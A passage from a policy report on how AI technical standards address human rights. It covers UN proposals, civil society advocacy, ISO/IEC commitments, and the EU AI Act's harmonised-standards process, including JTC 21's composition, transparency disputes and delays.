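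The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took a different approach in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It proposed an AI standards exchange, where standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of standards, evaluate them and identify gaps. In the summary of their response, Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), GPD and ECNL made broader criticisms without singling out the exchange. They thought the advisory body had given too little weight to coordinating norms around human rights, and feared that putting most of the new mechanisms in one UN office would make them harder for outsiders to influence.

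In February 2025, ECNL and Global Partners Digital asked that the UN's new scientific panel on AI reflect the work of ISO and IEEE and develop guidelines for human rights impact assessments (*Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025)). They also wanted standards bodies to have seats alongside civil society, and the panel to exclude anyone whom companies fund directly. Such a panel could give SC 42 a benchmark to cite but could not require the committee to use it.

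Part of the exchange has existed since July 2025, when the ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and others launched a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. The database helps a CSO find out which standards and reports exist, but it does not provide the evaluation that the advisory body proposed, in which civil society could question a standard's quality.

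### Meetings and alliances

GPD, ECNL, OHCHR and the European Commission ran the October 2023 workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, and GPD's Sheetal Kumar chaired it. The speakers agreed that fees, travel and jargon make it hard to take part in standard-setting. A researcher who studies standard-setting then complained that he had heard nothing that worked towards a solution. He said that "open doesn't mean accessible", because even a body that admits everyone requires years of attention from those who take part.

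Eva Ignatuschtschenko, a British official responsible for standards, gave the most practical reply. She thought that most standards have no human rights implications and that groups should concentrate on the few that do. She also advised them to work together and through proxies, as some had done on encryption standards (IGF). For SC 42, several CSOs could pay for one expert to sit on a mirror committee and report back to all of them, which is more realistic than expecting each group to learn the procedure.

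The organisers had planned for the workshop to produce practical guidelines. GPD and regional partners would then hold regional roundtables, using the guidelines as the baseline for regional action plans. The session report contains general takeaways and next steps but no guidelines, and it gives no dates or locations for the roundtables (IGF). In December 2024, GPD advertised for consultants on a project, running to September 2026, to support civil society in a range of standards bodies. The project's stated aim was to counter internet fragmentation. GPD's standards work has thus centred on the internet and its AI work on the UN, and neither has centred on SC 42 or IEEE.

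GPD also works through the Freedom Online Coalition, whose secretariat it has hosted. The coalition's 2024 joint statement, from a group of 41 countries, names AI among the technologies whose standards can affect human rights. The governments urged standards bodies to lower barriers for civil society and to begin human rights due diligence "within their respective mandates" (Freedom Online Coalition). The statement is not binding, even on the coalition's members, and governments have less direct control over SC 42 than over the ITU. A government could still act on the statement by paying for CSOs to sit on its national mirror committee. The statement does not mention GPD, so GPD's influence on the text is unknown.

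At the coalition's session on standards in June 2025, GPD's Rose Payne spoke about undersea cables, not AI. She explained that standards help keep cables reliable but cannot stop someone from cutting them on purpose. An audience member objected that nobody on the panel worked on technical standards, and rejected the idea that engineers and civil society are separate groups. Colin Perkins, a long-standing IETF participant, asked critics not to treat all standards bodies as alike, according to Digital Watch's *How Do Technical Standards Shape Connectivity and Inclusion* (2025). Payne answered that the two communities need people who can translate between them. Perkins's complaint is a fair criticism of much of the advocacy in this field. Anyone can already join many IEEE working groups, for example, so a usable request there would be to waive the ballot fee rather than to let civil society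 in.

### What the standards bodies have promised

The ITU secretariat wrote its November 2025 comparative study at the request of ITU-T's advisory group, using documents and conversations with staff and technical experts at the organisations concerned. It described access to documents and decisions in many bodies as effectively "pay-to-play". This criticism is fairly credible because insiders had little reason to exaggerate. The study's praise deserves more caution, since the secretariat listed the IEEE 7000 series as good practice but found little evidence that anyone uses the existing guidance on human rights. IEC was considering pilot projects and ISO saw growing support for checklists, but the study's options are not binding.

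In July 2025, OHCHR and GNI held a workshop in Geneva on what companies could do. Participants noted that a dominant technology company can make a standard fail by refusing to implement it, even if the standard wins a vote. Some reported that standards bodies were developing internal checks to flag projects with human rights implications. OHCHR and GNI's *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025) lists "exploring the feasibility" of adding human rights to review processes among the agreed next steps. The participants spoke under a rule that kept their names private, so nobody can hold a particular company or standards body to what it said.

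The Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025 is the only one of these texts in which the standards bodies made commitments of their own. IEC, ISO and ITU issued it at a summit in South Korea. The full text, in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), has four commitments:

- to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" when developing standards, which means considering how AI interacts with people and society
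- to deepen understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community of stakeholders
- to work with companies and governments on training and skills

The first is the most demanding, because an outsider could check whether new SC 42 projects consider social effects. The organisations could meet the second by holding more workshops. They added that standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle", but they set no deadline and named nobody to check progress. GNI read the statement as committing them to develop "rights-aware" AI standards, which is more than the organisations promised.

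IEEE did not issue the statement with them. Even at ISO, the leadership cannot fulfil the commitments alone, because national bodies set priorities and vote on drafts. ISO/IEC 42001 will change only if enough of their mirror committees support a revision.

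## European standards for the EU AI Act: harmonised standards and fundamental rights

The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 as a way for companies to meet one of the AI Act's requirements, but rejected it. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and set different aims for a management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually an organisation's own, so a company could manage that risk well and still harm the people its AI system assesses. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, the EU's usual term for the rights in its Charter.

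CEN and CENELEC therefore had to write a new standard. If the Commission accepts such a standard, the standard gains a legal effect in the EU that no ITU, ISO or IEEE text has by itself.

### From the Act to the presumption of conformity

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is used in certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment or policing, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The law reaches these systems through standards in six steps:

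1. The Act sets broad requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, also needs a quality management system.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to fill in the detail. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request in May 2023 and an updated one in June 2025. The request covers ten areas, listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
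3. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials can attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
4. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage called the Enquiry. They normally vote again on the revised text, in the Formal Vote.
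5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements.
6. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system breaks the law.

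Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can show compliance in another way. But they often matter more than their voluntary status suggests, because providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses, including recruitment. Biometric systems are an exception, because their providers can avoid an outside assessor only if they apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.

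ETSI is the third recognised European standards body, but the Commission did not include it in the AI Act request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), a separate request on cybersecurity that supports the Cyber Resilience Act, does include ETSI. ETSI's work could affect high-risk AI indirectly, since a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

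After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. CSOs have no such right, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object for them.

### What the drafters of a risk management standard must decide

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to identify the risks its system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, address them and test the results. As an article in The European Files points out, it does not define the scope or methods of this work. In its draft request, the Commission told the standards bodies to ensure "a high level of protection" of fundamental rights, which leaves those bodies to decide how high that level should be.

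Imagine a company that sells software for shortlisting job applicants. It tests the software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications, and the software shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The company can nearly close the gap by retraining the software, but the new version misses more of the strongest candidates. It looks to the risk management standard to find out whether it may sell the original version. To give it an answer, the drafters would have to make several judgements:

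| Words in Article 9 | What the drafters must decide |
|---|---|
| "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" | Whether to check every Charter right or a short list, and whether to ask job applicants what worries them |
| "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Whether to plan for an employer who uses the scores to choose whom to dismiss |
| "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Which groups to compare, on which measure, and how large a gap is too large |
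| "judged to be acceptable" | Who makes this judgement, and whether better hiring can outweigh women's lower chances |

JTC 21 could set a maximum gap. That would be easy to check, but EU discrimination law sets no single limit. A court would ask whether the practice that disadvantages women serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so a company could stay under the committee's maximum and still discriminate unlawfully. The committee could instead require a procedure and let the company choose the limit. The company might then record the gap, call it acceptable and start selling, much like the employer in the ISO/IEC 42001 example.

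The Commission's review criteria make this harder. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, which favours a numerical threshold. But a standard should also avoid interpreting the law, and setting an acceptable gap between men and women seems to require that. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of technical detail was among the main problems.

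JTC 21 was still working on the risk management standard in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so outsiders can comment only on the draft released for the Enquiry.

### What GPD has said about the Act

GPD commented on the EU's plans in 2020 and 2021, but it does not appear to have published anything on the harmonised standards or JTC 21.

Global Partners Digital (2020) responded to the Commission's White Paper on AI, which came before the draft Act. It fully supported requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, nearly all of which JTC 21 is now turning into standards. It also wanted a human rights impact assessment before anyone developed or used a particular AI technology. It wrote that it had no comments on compliance and enforcement, where it could have asked who would fill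 in the details.

One of GPD's proposals for facial recognition in public places was that companies and authorities provide a technical interface for independent testers to check for unfair differences in performance between groups. This proposal would suit a standard well. Outsiders could use such tests to challenge a system that benefits from a presumption of conformity.

The draft Act of April 2021 already contained that presumption. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the European Commission's AI Regulation* (2021) called the draft a positive step and supported the duties on providers of high-risk systems. It asked for wider bans on facial recognition and social scoring, and for impact assessments of some systems outside the high-risk category, but did not discuss standards. The final Act requires public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI to assess its impact on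 fundamental rights. This meets part of GPD's 2020 request, but the duty falls on a system's users rather than its provider, and the Commission has not asked for a standard on how to carry out the assessment.

GPD's general argument for human rights expertise in standard-setting plainly applies to JTC 21, but other organisations have made the case there.

### Who should decide what protects a right

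The EU has used harmonised standards since the 1980s to show that products are safe. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) pointed out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never used them to show compliance with fundamental rights. People broadly agree that a kettle should not catch fire, so engineers can concentrate on preventing it, but there is no comparable agreement on how many qualified women a recruitment system may overlook.

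In March 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret rights, and argued that the Act in effect delegated political decisions to them. Among other things, it suggested a benchmarking institute to write more substantive standards on questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered poorly.

BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, went further and wanted to bar standards from defining fundamental rights at all. But someone still has to decide what Article 9 requires of the recruitment software. If no standard does, the company decides first, and a regulator or court may review its decision years later.

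Yeung and Shaw would give the most contested decisions to the Commission, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Act already allows this by letting the Commission issue "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity, if suitable standards are missing or inadequate. Using them would put a public institution in charge, though the Commission would still need technical help and would also face lobbying. In February 2026 it had no plans to issue any, but said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

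Others want to improve the committees. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, ran a project to bring in more civil society groups. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* explains that companies will have a strong incentive to follow the standards, so civil society needs a voice in writing them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* also recommends stronger civil society and academic representation, along with mandatory independent audits. Audits would help when a company applies a good standard badly, a problem that broader participation doesn't solve.

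The Commission mainly replied that JTC 21 does not make the final decision, because the Commission reviews every standard before citing it. It also defended industry's central role, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of those specifications. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the Enquiry is open to all interested parties and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work.

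These replies answer the charge that nobody supervises the committee. They are a weaker answer to the Ada Lovelace Institute, because the Commission accepts that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. A limit on the gap between men and women could easily be treated as technical content. The most defensible arrangement would be for JTC 21 to specify how to measure such a gap and for the Commission to state publicly how large a gap the law allows.

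*Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, 2025) covers sectors from healthcare to defence and reports high compliance costs, which could keep start-ups out of the market, and unequal influence in the committees. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has an interest in the outcome. Still, his findings suggest that large companies' influence worries small businesses as well as rights groups.

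### Who takes part in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission responded by citing a survey, begun that March by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which CSOs, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

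The two results may be compatible. A self-employed consultant may count as an independent in the survey and as a consultant in the Observatory's figures, and the membership may have changed between the two counts. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients. Such disclosure would settle much of the argument.

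Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. In interviews, JTC 21 experts have said that large companies can afford to send teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to do the work. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights has also caused confusion among those drafting the standards.

Civil society has a real presence. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, are active participants. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the group responsible for the risk management standard. The EU regularly funds four organisations: ANEC, the trade union confederation, Small Business Standards and the environmental coalition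 ECOS. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for standards work in every field, not only AI.

In January 2026 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency also agreed to contribute its research and expertise to JTC 21 (FRA). This partly addresses the doubt about expertise, but the agency's advice does not make the committee's decisions more democratic.

The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a reasonable objection to the rules, but it does not justify withholding experts' affiliations.

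The two sides also disagreed about the law. In a 2024 case, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited, so it does not cover drafts or minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not taken a position on drafting documents.

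Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she suggested ways the Commission could encourage more openness. The decision leaves JTC 21's minutes and affiliations unpublished unless the standards bodies agree to change their practice.

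### Delays, shortcuts and new dates

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard that passed its Enquiry vote could also be published without a Formal Vote.

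The public could still comment during the Enquiry, but national bodies could lose their vote on the revised text. Under the usual procedure, a CSO whose comment the drafters had rejected could ask its national body to vote against the final version. The small drafting groups also favoured people who already had the time to attend, which made it harder for newcomers to influence the text before the Enquiry.

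The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* says it came out in the summer of 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October. The other requested standards were still in development that month. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so following it gives the recruitment company no presumption that the gap between men and women is acceptable.

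The delays also changed the law. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, ETUC reported. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. Parliament approved the final AI text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus*. The Council of member states approved it later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

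The final text sets fixed dates, which prevent a slow committee from delaying the law further. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Job applicants must still wait 16 months longer for the Act's main protections.

The new timetable is already tight. Kilian found that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. For recruitment software, they would therefore have needed all the standards by 2 December 2026, but as of October the Commission had cited only one.

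If the other standards arrive too late, the Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. By October 2026, it had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It instead points their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. In both cases, a CSO may for now gain more by lobbying the Commission's AI Office than by joining a national standards committee.
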